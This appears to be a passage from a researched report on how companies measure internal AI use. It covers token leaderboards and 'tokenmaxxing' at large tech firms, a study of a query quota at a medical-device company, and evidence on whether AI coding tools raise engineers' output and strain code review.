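| The same mix as the Pegatron developer | $0.57 | $34 million |

Meta probably got a discount as well, since Anthropic negotiates prices with large customers. Meta's staff also used OpenAI and Google models and in-house tools, so Anthropic's prices apply to only part of the total. Gergely guesses the real bill could still have been more than $100 million.

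Meta warned in its June memo that internal AI use would cost "billions" in 2026, which allows a rough check. At $900 million a month, the total would be almost $11 billion a year. A total of $2 billion would average $167 million a month, and April was probably below average because use was growing so quickly. Nobody outside Meta knows the bill for the 30 days, but between $34 million and $170 million seems much more likely than $900 million.

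The Pegatron case also makes Meta's token count look less absurd. At that developer's rate, fewer than 4,000 people would use 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and Meta has more than 85,000 employees, so the total alone is not evidence of gaming. The top user's 281 billion tokens are harder to explain. They average about 108,000 per second, day and night, and would cost around $160,000 at the Pegatron price or $1.4 million at the $5 price that Munis used.

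Because of caching, a token leaderboard also doesn't rank people by how much their AI use costs. An agent that rereads 500,000 tokens of stored text 100 times adds 50 million tokens to its user's count and costs $25. An agent that writes 1 million tokens of new text also costs $25, but adds only a fiftieth as many tokens to the count.

### Four ways to inflate the count

The engineers' accounts describe four main kinds of low-value use. Each creates different costs for the company, only some of which appear on the token bill. The table below uses invented token counts and times, the Pegatron price of $0.57 per million tokens, and a rate of $100 an hour for an engineer's time.

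| Low-value use | Tokens | Token cost | Engineer's time lost | Cost of that time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the documentation already says | 500,000 | $0.30 | 5 minutes | $8 | Small, unless the answer is wrong |
| Building a prototype for the bin | 20 million | $11 | 30 minutes | $50 | None, if it really goes in the bin |
| Leaving an agent running overnight | 288 million | $164 | 2 minutes | $3 | None, unless the agent can change something |
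| Using an agent where handwork is faster | 5 million | $3 | 40 minutes | $67 | Possibly serious, because the result goes into the product |

In three of the four rows, the engineer's time costs more than the tokens. A finance department that looked only at the AI bill would target the idle agents and might never notice the engineer who spends 40 extra minutes getting an agent to make a one-line change.

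An engineer who wants to climb a ranking will prefer to run idle agents, which add by far the most tokens for the least effort. Someone who only wants to avoid looking like a low user needs only a few pointless questions and prototypes. This matches the reports fairly well, since the people chasing a high position at Meta and Amazon automated their use, while the worried engineer at Microsoft padded usage by hand.

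Agents doing needless work can cause harm beyond their cost if they have access to real systems. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that MeshClaw agents could sort email, use Slack and start code releases. Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a secondhand digest, mentions reports of Meta employees telling agents to make meaningless code changes. Any such change that reaches review also wastes a colleague's time.

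Throwaway prototypes are less dangerous, and an engineer may learn something by building one, but trouble starts when someone decides to keep it. Vincent Gusdorf, who heads AI analytics at the credit-rating firm Moody's, told O'Brien for *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026) that it is "very easy to create something you don't need with AI".

Quality probably suffers most when engineers use an agent for real work that it does badly. One Meta developer told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some of the company's outages, as if the person responsible cared more about the amount of code than about the product. Conaway also warns that people rewarded for volume may accept poor code without a proper review, creating technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder.

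Engineers could also move up a leaderboard by choosing a model that uses more tokens for the same work, and nobody reading their prompts would see anything odd. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight AI models attempt 500 real programming problems, four times each. On the same problems, two of the models used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than OpenAI's GPT-5.

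Even without gaming, the token count depends a lot on luck. When Bai and colleagues gave the same model the same problem four times, the highest count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Using more tokens didn't reliably help. Success rates rose a little between the attempt with the fewest tokens and the next one, then levelled off. In the attempts that used the most tokens, the agents tended to open and edit the same files over and over, so a leaderboard would give the most credit for attempts in which the agent got stuck.

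### How much gaming was there?

These accounts come from very few people, nearly all of them anonymous. Gergely spoke to a few engineers at Meta and quotes one each at Microsoft and Salesforce. The Financial Times based its description of MeshClaw on three people familiar with the matter, and its account of KiroRank's closure on two, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Engineers annoyed by a policy are also more likely to talk to a journalist than those who used an agent to fix a bug and had no complaint.

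The 60 trillion figure comes from one copy of one leaderboard, which The Information obtained, so the evidence is weaker than the number of articles repeating it suggests. The copy shows how many tokens people used, but not what they used them for.

The executives' statements are better evidence that the problem was real. Treadwell, Bosworth and Parikh all told their staff not to use AI just to use it. They had little reason to say so if nobody was doing it, and admitting the waste was awkward for companies that sell AI or invest heavily in it. But the executives were also worried about rapidly rising bills, which honest use can cause too, and none of them said how much of the use was padding.

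So people gamed the metric at all four companies, and at least some did it deliberately and repeatedly. The share of engineers involved is unknown and could be 2% or 40%. Estimating it requires logs of what people asked the AI, which researchers had at the medical-device company with the usage quota.

It is also hard to say how much the leaderboards added. Coding agents improved quickly during the same months, and managers were demanding more AI use. Gergely also reports that spending on agents rose sharply at many technology companies. None of the four companies has published a comparison between teams that could see a ranking and similar teams that couldn't.

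### Did the leaderboards spread experimentation?

Defenders of leaderboards don't usually claim that tokens measure productivity. The technology analyst Noah Brier, quoted by Wallstreetcn, doubted that Meta's contest made sense as a measure but said that turning around such a large organisation can require managers to "purposely overcorrect". *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Wu, whose company makes the coding agent Devin, told an interviewer that tokenmaxxing was "directionally correct" but that some companies had got carried away. Wu has a commercial interest in the use of coding agents, but he wants companies to rank engineers by output rather than tokens.

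This defence has some merit. The Amazon employee who automated useless prompts presumably learned how to automate prompts. Many of the comments under the announcement of KiroRank's closure asked for it back, so at least some people enjoyed it. A joke title also puts less pressure on people than a warning from a manager, if they believe it is only a joke.

A ranking alone doesn't spread good ideas, though, because it doesn't show how the top users work with AI. Someone still has to ask them, as Shopify's head of engineering does with his company's heaviest users, or they have to show their colleagues. At Salesforce, engineers from six teams each demonstrated one way they used AI, more than 400 colleagues attended, and several teams then reused the prompts and scripts.

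A long-serving Meta engineer believed that the real goal of Claudeonomics was to collect training data, "even if no one said it out loud". More AI use produces more traces, the records of what people asked and what the agent did, and Meta could use these to train its next coding model. The engineer thought Meta could afford to collect data in such an expensive way.

Meta hasn't confirmed that the leaderboard was meant to collect training data, and the evidence is mixed. The company does want better training data for coding. It has a division that creates programming tasks to improve MetaCode, its own coding assistant, and it wants employees to use MetaCode instead of Claude. But Meta says an employee built the leaderboard independently, and the traces would make poor training data unless someone filtered out those of agents doing pointless work. Meta may well have found a use for the traces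 afterwards without having planned the leaderboard to get them.

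## Requiring a minimum amount of AI use: a quota tested in one company

Gong and colleagues obtained query logs, which are missing for Meta and Amazon, from a Chinese medical-device company that set a usage quota. The logs from the company, which they call MedTech Corp, contain the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to its AI assistant between March and December 2025. For part of that period, the company required each employee to send 200 queries a month, and it later lowered the quota to 100.

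### The assistant and the rule

MedTech Corp built its assistant on language models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, then trained it on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Employees typed questions into a chat window. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. An engineer could look up a competitor's product without going through scattered documents.

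The company opened the assistant to everyone outside production on 1 March 2025, but only 14.8% had tried it by the end of the month. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff to send at least 200 queries a month, or about ten per working day. The penalty for missing the quota was a formal warning the first time and after that a fine of 200 yuan, about 7% of average monthly performance-based pay. Gong, Li and Pu (2026) add in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption at a Leading Medical Device Firm* that the warning applied only to people who sent fewer than 180 queries.

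To find out what the queries were for, Gong and colleagues first marked those that exactly matched an earlier query by the same person in the same month. They then had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, sort every query into one of three groups:

- clearly work-related, such as how to respond to a foreign customer who complains about the colour of a drug ingredient;
- loosely work-related, such as a general spreadsheet problem (only about 3% of queries);
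- personal or off-task, such as whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

The model received each query along with the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date or the quota that applied, so knowing the period couldn't bias its labels. Three people also labelled 1,000 random queries. The model's agreement with their majority label scored 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

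Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it was repeated or off-task, and counted the rest as useful. This standard is generous. An employee could get credit for a work-related query by typing a single technical term from their field, or for ten queries by asking the same question in ten different wordings. The measure can also count genuine queries as low quality, because people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. It probably counts more padding as useful than genuine queries as low quality, but the text of the queries alone isn't enough to confirm this.

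### What people did to reach 200

The quota got many people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46% of employees had sent it at least one query, and by the end of June 59.1% had. About four in ten still hadn't used it once in three months, even though they risked a fine.

Those who did use it tracked their query counts closely. In a typical month under the first quota, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, a number few people's work would happen to require, and 95% sent no more than 220. People aimed for 200 even though 180 was enough to avoid a warning, perhaps because they didn't know about the margin or didn't want to rely on it.

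Employees left much of their required AI use until late in the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few days accounted for 7 to 8%. Under the first quota, 31% of all queries were repeated or off-task.

Every branch got the quota on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The quota probably explains why so many people first tried the assistant in April, the month the rule took effect, although some would have done so anyway because the tool was only a month old. Nothing except the quota explains the spike at exactly 200. The figures are weaker evidence of learning, because one query counted as trying the tool, even if the person never found a use for the answer.

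### Some branches changed and others didn't

Three months later, branches reported that employees found the quota of 200 queries time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters cut it to 100 in July, but announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule and told their staff, while others took it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept the old quota for the rest of the year.

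This confusion gave the researchers a comparison group. In a hypothetical example, people in a branch that switches to the lower quota in July average 100 queries in June and 64 in July. Some of that drop might be due to summer holidays. In branches still on the old quota, the average falls from 90 to 83 over the same period. The lower quota then accounts for the difference between the two drops, 36 − 7 = 29 queries. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the lower quota.

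That assumption looks reasonable here. Queries and sales followed similar paths in both groups before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. Staff in the branches that switched later kept clustering around 200 until their own quota changed, so news of the lower quota doesn't seem to have changed their behaviour.

| Monthly result per employee | Effect of lowering the quota | 95% confidence interval |
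|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Useful queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared when the quota fell from 200 to 100 were repeated or off-task. Queries per employee fell by much less than 100 because many employees had never sent close to 200, and the average over the whole period was only about 96. People still aimed for the new quota, with 11% of active users sending exactly 100 queries. But a quarter of active users now exceeded the quota by more than 10%, compared with only 5% under the old quota. The share of low-quality queries dropped from 31% to 18%.

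The small change in useful queries is an average of two opposite changes. Employees who had come close to 200 in at least one month sent 39 fewer low-quality queries after the switch, but also 20 fewer useful ones. Everyone else sent 13 fewer low-quality queries and 14 more useful ones. So the higher quota had been prompting some queries that at least looked like work. The confidence interval also includes an average loss of 14 useful queries a month, and when Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend, the estimated loss rose to about 9.

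Under the lower quota, employees sent 11.5 more of the most specific queries a month. The model gave its top relevance score to these queries, which were about a concrete daily task, with a named product and a particular customer, dataset or constraint. Employees' requests also became clearer. They may have taken more care over each query because they had fewer to get through.

No branch abolished the quota, so the study can't tell whether 100 was better than 50, or than none at all.

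### Where did the extra sales come from?

The sales result is the most striking and the hardest to explain. It comes from a little over 500 salespeople in eight branches. Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople may have spent less time on filler queries, used the assistant for better purposes, or lost less selling time to catching up at the end of the month. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

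By a rough estimate, the saved time isn't enough. Salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month after the switch. If each query took two minutes, that would free one hour, or 0.6% of a 160-hour month. Even at ten minutes each, it would free only about 3%.

Better queries don't seem to be enough to explain the estimated effect on sales either. Among the salespeople, each extra low-quality query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, and each extra useful query with about 0.018% higher sales. At those rates, sending 28 fewer low-quality queries and two fewer useful ones should raise sales by about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect. These correlations are crude and could understate the real link, but they would have to be ten times too small to explain the full effect.

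The timing might matter more, because if many hospitals place their orders in the last week of the month, an hour spent on filler queries that week could lose a deal. Or something else may have improved in the branches that switched. The estimate barely changes when the researchers leave out any one of the eight branches, and it passes a statistical test designed for so few branches, so it is probably not pure chance. Still, the true effect could easily be 1% or 2%, and managers can trust its direction more than its size.

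The evidence on total queries is also weaker than it first appeared. Gong, Li and Pu's case study, published in January 2026, reported that salespeople who made more queries sold less, but the fuller analysis in September found no clear relationship between sales and total queries. A relationship appeared only after the researchers separated the useful queries from the rest, which a manager with a simple usage dashboard couldn't have done.

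### Other companies that told people to use AI

Some technology companies have gone further than a small fine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Neither case came with a measurement of its effect on the work.

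He and colleagues measured what happened at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. This output target applied to the engineering organisation as a whole, with no minimum for each person, and engineers could use as many tokens as they liked. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

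The researchers looked for signs that people had gamed the target:

- If pressure alone had raised the count, it should have jumped for everyone soon after the announcement. Most of the increase attributed to AI came only after each developer started using the tools, and it grew as they used them more.
- If engineers had split their work, pull requests should have become smaller. The median grew from 35 to 61 lines.
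- If they had added trivial changes, routine maintenance should have grown fastest. New features and bug fixes grew faster.
- If they had just worked longer, they should have been active on many more days. The average went from 14.1 to 15.2 days a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The size check is less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago, because an agent can now write a padded change and split it into smaller ones. He and his colleagues also say that none of these checks measures what the extra code accomplished. But the company doesn't seem to have had a spike like the one at MedTech Corp. It had asked for something closer to the work itself, and no engineer had a personal number to reach by the 30th.

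The developers who used AI most at this company roughly tripled their pull requests, while light users saw no increase. He and colleagues acknowledge that heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause, so a manager who set a usage minimum because of this difference might not see the same gains.

A minimum also doesn't give people time to learn. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of how developers take up AI tools, describes a "productivity pressure paradox" in which companies expect the tools to speed up work but leave developers to learn them without slowing down. Under time pressure, people fall back on methods they already know. An engineer under that pressure who also has to send 200 queries will probably send easy ones.

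Dunham (2026), in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, interviews Harvard Business School professors Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang, who call this sort of compliance "symbolic adoption". Narayandas compares it to when sales software was first introduced and salespeople refused to enter their data because they feared it would reveal how they won deals. The professors think people resist AI mainly because it threatens their sense of being good at their jobs, and that orders from the top make this worse. The interview includes no measurements of a mandate's effect. Their explanation would fit the four in ten at MedTech Corp who never opened the assistant, but those people may simply have been busy.

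Some evidence supports a gentler approach. *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, from Stanford's AI institute, describes two similar divisions of a law firm that got the same AI tool for drafting documents. One manager presented it to the paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for, then gave them training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and time set aside to experiment. The second group used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more. Because the comparison covers only two divisions with different managers, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from how the tool was presented and how much from the time set aside. The second approach also took some working time, which a quota does not appear to require.

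### What carries over to engineering teams

MedTech Corp had roughly 9,000 employees, including more than 2,000 salespeople and about 1,000 research and development engineers. Few of those engineers are likely to write software full time. The assistant was a chat tool from early 2025, well before coding agents did most of the programming at leading AI companies.

The clustering around the quota very probably carries over to engineering teams. It appeared in dozens of branches under a mild penalty, and it moved to the new quota when the company changed it. Engineers at Salesforce described much the same thing with their monthly spending minimum. Off-task use seems to carry over too, judging by the padded usage at Salesforce and Amazon.

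A quota is likely to help engineers less. At MedTech Corp, 14.8% of staff had tried the tool at the start, whereas He and colleagues cite a 2026 figure of over 70% of developers using AI every day. A quota might still help when a company introduces an unfamiliar kind of tool, or on a team that has avoided agents without trying them.

Meeting a quota with filler would also take less time but cost more money for engineers with coding agents. Employees at MedTech Corp had to type their filler queries, which took time from other work. An engineer can meet a token quota by starting one long agent run on the last evening of the month. Lowering the quota might therefore reduce the company's AI bill without increasing its output. It would help output more if engineers had been meeting the quota by using agents for jobs they could do faster by hand.

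### Looking for the same signs in a company's own logs

A company with a usage minimum can repeat most of this analysis in a few days. In a hypothetical example, a department has 100 engineers, and each must send an AI assistant at least 100 requests a month.

| Requests in the month | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Under 80 | 24 |
| 80–99 | 6 |
| 100–119 | 50 |
| 120–139 | 12 |
| 140 or more | 8 |

1. **Look for a pile just above the minimum.** Economists call this bunching. The bands on either side of 100–119 contain 6 and 12 engineers, an average of 9, so a smooth distribution would put about 9 in the middle band. There are 50, or 41 more than expected. Those 41 people are probably working to the number, although some may have reached it with perfectly good questions.

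2. **Compare the end of the month with the beginning.** The department sends 9,600 requests in 20 working days, 5,400 of them in the first 15 days, or 360 a day. At that pace the last five days would bring 1,800 requests, but they bring 4,200. The extra 2,400 look like a rush to meet the minimum. A release at the end of the month could cause the same surge, so the manager should check a month from before the rule.

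3. **Count exact duplicates by the same person.** Suppose there are 1,200. Engineers have honest reasons to repeat short commands such as "run the tests again", and the count should leave those out.

4. **Check a random sample for relevance.** Out of 400 of the remaining 8,400 requests, 40 have nothing to do with work. That is 10%, or about 840 requests, although with a sample of this size the real number could be anywhere from about 590 to 1,090. Together with the duplicates, about 2,040 requests are low quality, or 21% of the total.

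5. **Subtract what people did before the rule.** If the same department used to send 2,000 requests a month, 100 of them low quality, the minimum has brought in 7,600 more requests. Of these, 1,940 are low quality and 5,660 at least look like work.

The last figure is an upper limit on the rule's benefit. The logs don't record whether anyone used the answers, which Gong and colleagues couldn't observe either. Part of the increase may also have come from better tools, so a fair test would compare the department with a similar one that has no rule or adopts it a few months later. Introducing the rule in stages requires almost nothing extra and would give the company this comparison, which MedTech Corp got by accident.

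Many companies can't do all five steps for coding agents. Agarwal and colleagues note that model providers don't share session content by default and that few companies record it, so an employer usually has only token counts. The employer can still look for engineers whose spending stops just past the minimum, or for long runs that start on the last evening of the month.

High token use with little code output is weak evidence of gaming. Among weeks in which JetBrains engineers made similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. Differences that large could come from the model, the task or an engineer's habits, so a manager who investigated every week of high use would mostly bother people who had done nothing wrong.

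Clean logs are also weak evidence that engineers are using AI for real work. An engineer could write a script that spreads pointless requests evenly over the month and has an AI model reword each one. These requests would pass the checks for timing and duplicates, and possibly the relevance check if they mentioned the right product. Most people at MedTech Corp apparently didn't bother to hide what they were doing, but engineers who knew about these checks might.

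### The cost of reading what people ask

Gong and colleagues published some of the queries, without names, to illustrate their categories. One employee asked for a groom's wedding speech. Another wrote about lost friendships and past mistakes, and a third typed, "I need to overcome some real-life difficulties."

The researchers left out names but sent the model each query with the person's position, branch and department, through DeepSeek's own online service. In a small office, those details might be enough to identify the writer. Engineers' queries could also contain the company's own code, complaints about a manager, questions about an illness or a draft resignation letter.

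Reading such logs can make them less useful. A new engineer who thinks the boss might see a basic question may not ask it, although basic questions are among the best uses of an assistant. Others may switch to a private account, where the company can't count their requests or protect its code.

Only the relevance check requires reading the requests. Bunching and the month-end surge can be detected from counts and times alone. A program can find duplicates by converting each request to a code and comparing the codes, since identical requests get identical codes. A company could save the relevance check for when the others look bad, tell staff about it in advance, remove names and job details, run the model on its own machines and report only totals for large groups. It would also have to promise not to discipline anyone over what it found, and keep that promise.

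A company could also ask employees whether the minimum is wasting their time. MedTech Corp's headquarters halved its quota because employees complained, before it had looked at any queries.

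## Checking whether more code means more value

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states that the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to 30 September as in 2024, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Anthropic presented this as evidence that Claude amplifies its employees' work, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are 45 times as productive.

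A rise that large shows that typing no longer limits how much code the company produces, since nobody can work 45 times as many hours, but it shows much less about value. According to Montoro, the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits. It also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that reaches the live product without human corrections.

The share of code written by AI can depend heavily on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an earlier estimate, put AI's share at about half of the lines Anthropic merged. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once.

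An average also doesn't show who produced the code. If 95 of 100 engineers wrote 5 times as much as before, and the other five ran large groups of agents and produced 805 times as much, the average would still be 45 times.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had published an 8-fold figure for the second quarter of 2026. If both figures measured the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Agents did improve quickly, but the figures use different base periods and may use different definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and adds that the company doesn't reward people for lines of code. That removes one reason to pad the count, though agents can still write long code without being asked to.

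### From a code count to a guess about output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what 8 times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. Kwa's simplest model multiplies code by everything else the researcher does, such as thinking, running experiments and writing up results:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows M-fold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of M^β. Each extra piece of code adds less than the one before, because the ideas about what to build haven't grown as much.

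Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the middle of the range people thought reasonable for AI researchers. Most product engineers spend less of their time coding. Houck and colleagues put the share at about 15% for new code, or 25 to 30% with testing and debugging. The last column below extends Kwa's formula to the newer figure from the October filing, which came out after Kwa wrote.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Output if code grows 8-fold | Output if code grows 45-fold |
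|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 30% | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 15% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

The same 45-fold rise could therefore go with nearly seven times the output or less than twice, depending on the job. And this assumes that each new line is as useful as an old one, which Kwa gives several reasons to doubt:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, an 8-fold rise in lines is only a 4.4-fold rise in comparable code.
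- People build things that they would never have written by hand. Kwa's colleagues have made a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks, and one project's entire statistical method got redone for a single check.
- The number of contributors can change. Anthropic counted anyone who had written code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if everyone else carried on as before.

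Kwa gets a range of 1.84 to 2.08 times after adjusting for longer code and for AI helping less with high-stakes code. But Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the rise, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Even that would not make the company's research 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. A product team can face similar limits when it has to wait for customers, lawyers or a release date.

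### Felt speed and measured speed

A company can also ask its engineers how much more they produce with AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic poll of 130 research staff from March 2026, in which the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with AI. Kwa puts code per person in that quarter at 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level, so the respondents don't seem to have simply equated code with output. But their estimates may also be too high.

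The best-known evidence that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed is METR's randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Vella and Blincoe note that the developers estimated AI had reduced their time by 20%. Fortune reported that the slowdown surprised the researchers.

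The slowdown was measured in a small group of developers using early-2025 tools, so the result is now dated. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked may have lasted longer, because a better model doesn't obviously help people estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

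Some developers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they feared being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, or 22% overall. If the developer holds back those two, the measured saving will be only 5%.

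METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One of the 2025 trial's authors raised a different problem in comments quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. People who use AI all the time may get worse at working without it, so a later trial could find a bigger speedup even if the tools hadn't improved.

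Surveys avoid the problem of getting people to work without AI, but they depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers could be right. An engineer who gets an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast. If the dashboard is only as useful as what the engineer normally does in an hour and a half, the engineer has produced only 1.5 times as much value in that hour.

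Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

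METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time people had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. This method would count all the time an experienced engineer would have needed to build the dashboard without AI.

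### What the records of whole teams add

A trial that times single tasks can't show what happens to a change after its author has finished. Experiments inside companies come a little closer to showing this because they count completed tasks over weeks or months. *Vibe Coding* cites field experiments in which developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks per week. Vella and Blincoe add that less experienced developers gained the most in this kind of research.

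Telemetry, the automatic record of what people do in their tools, covers many more people and includes review and failures. *Vibe Coding* reports a 441% rise in code review time, on top of the growth in bugs and incidents in the Faros AI data. How much of that rise is extra work for reviewers depends on how review time is defined. Microsoft, for instance, counts from when an engineer opens a pull request until it merges, including days when nobody looks at it. By that definition, a long queue can multiply review time even if reviewers spend no longer reading.

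It is also hard to use telemetry to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same months. The timing of the increase was stronger evidence of AI's effect at the software company that doubled its merged pull requests per developer, but nobody measured the value of the additional code.

| Evidence | Who and when | What it measures | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original trial | 16 developers, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
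| METR's second trial | 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter |
| The same trial | 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter |
| Field experiments in *Vibe Coding* | Developers inside companies | Tasks completed per week | 26% more |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Felt speed | 3 times |
| The same survey | The same people | Felt value | 1.4 to 2 times |
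| METR's transcripts | 7 technical staff, January 2026 | Estimated time saved | 1.5 to 13 times |
| Kwa's model | Anthropic, spring 2026 | Output inferred from code volume | About 2.5 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. The largest numbers are people's impressions or a model's estimates of work without AI, and the smallest come from timing comparable tasks. Better tools explain some of the rest, since the same group of developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year. AI also helps less with complicated or unfamiliar problems than with certain coding tasks, for which Houck and colleagues cite a time reduction of up to 56%. If new code takes up 15% of the week, even a 56% saving on all of it would free only about 8% of the week.

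*Vibe Coding* proposes that the age of the code explains most of the differences, with real gains on new projects and smaller gains or losses on mature ones. That is plausible, because an agent working on an old system has to respect decisions that nobody wrote down. But no study in the review was designed to test the idea, and METR's second trial doesn't support it. The new developers in that trial worked on a wider range of projects, including younger ones, yet they had the smaller estimated gain. The intervals overlap so much that this isn't good evidence against the idea either.

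### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a team of eight engineers submits 40 changes a week and each change takes a colleague 45 minutes to review. The team needs 30 hours of review a week. Each engineer can spare five hours, so the team has 40 hours available and no change waits long.

Then the team gets coding agents and submits 80 changes a week, which need 60 hours of review. In the 40 available hours, the engineers can review about 53 changes, and the queue grows by about 27 a week. After four weeks, 107 changes are waiting, and a new one waits two weeks for review. After twelve weeks, the wait is six weeks.

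A manager who counts submitted changes will see output double, while customers get at most a third more changes than before. The gap might not be obvious in the first week or two, when the queue is still short.

The engineers could clear the queue by each spending 2.5 more hours a week on review. That adds up to 20 hours a week, or half of one engineer's time, which may be worthwhile if the agents save much more time than that on writing code. But the engineers would have to take those hours from other work, and an engineer who gets credit only for submitted changes has no reason to do that.

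They could also read faster. At 30 minutes per change, 40 hours is just enough to review all 80. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, a 45-minute review catches 70% of those faults, and a 30-minute review catches 50%. Before the agents, the team submitted 4 faulty changes a week, and 1.2 got through. Now it submits 8, and 4 get through. The team merges twice as many changes, but customers encounter more than three times as many faults.

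AI can do some of the reviewing, and how much that helps depends on what is left for people to do.

| Who reviews the 80 changes | Human hours needed | Changes reviewed | Weekly growth of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, 45 minutes each | 60 | 53 | 27 |
| AI checks first, people need 30 minutes each | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| The same, but people spend 10 more minutes on false alarms | 53 | 60 | 20 |
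| AI alone approves 32 routine changes, people read 48 for 45 minutes each | 36 | 80 | 0 |
| The same, but the 48 are harder and take an hour each | 48 | 72 | 8 |

The second row has no slack, so one week with a holiday or an outage would leave a backlog that never clears. The last row is easy to overlook when planning. If AI takes the simple changes, the changes left for people will be harder on average than before, and a forecast based on 45 minutes will be too optimistic.

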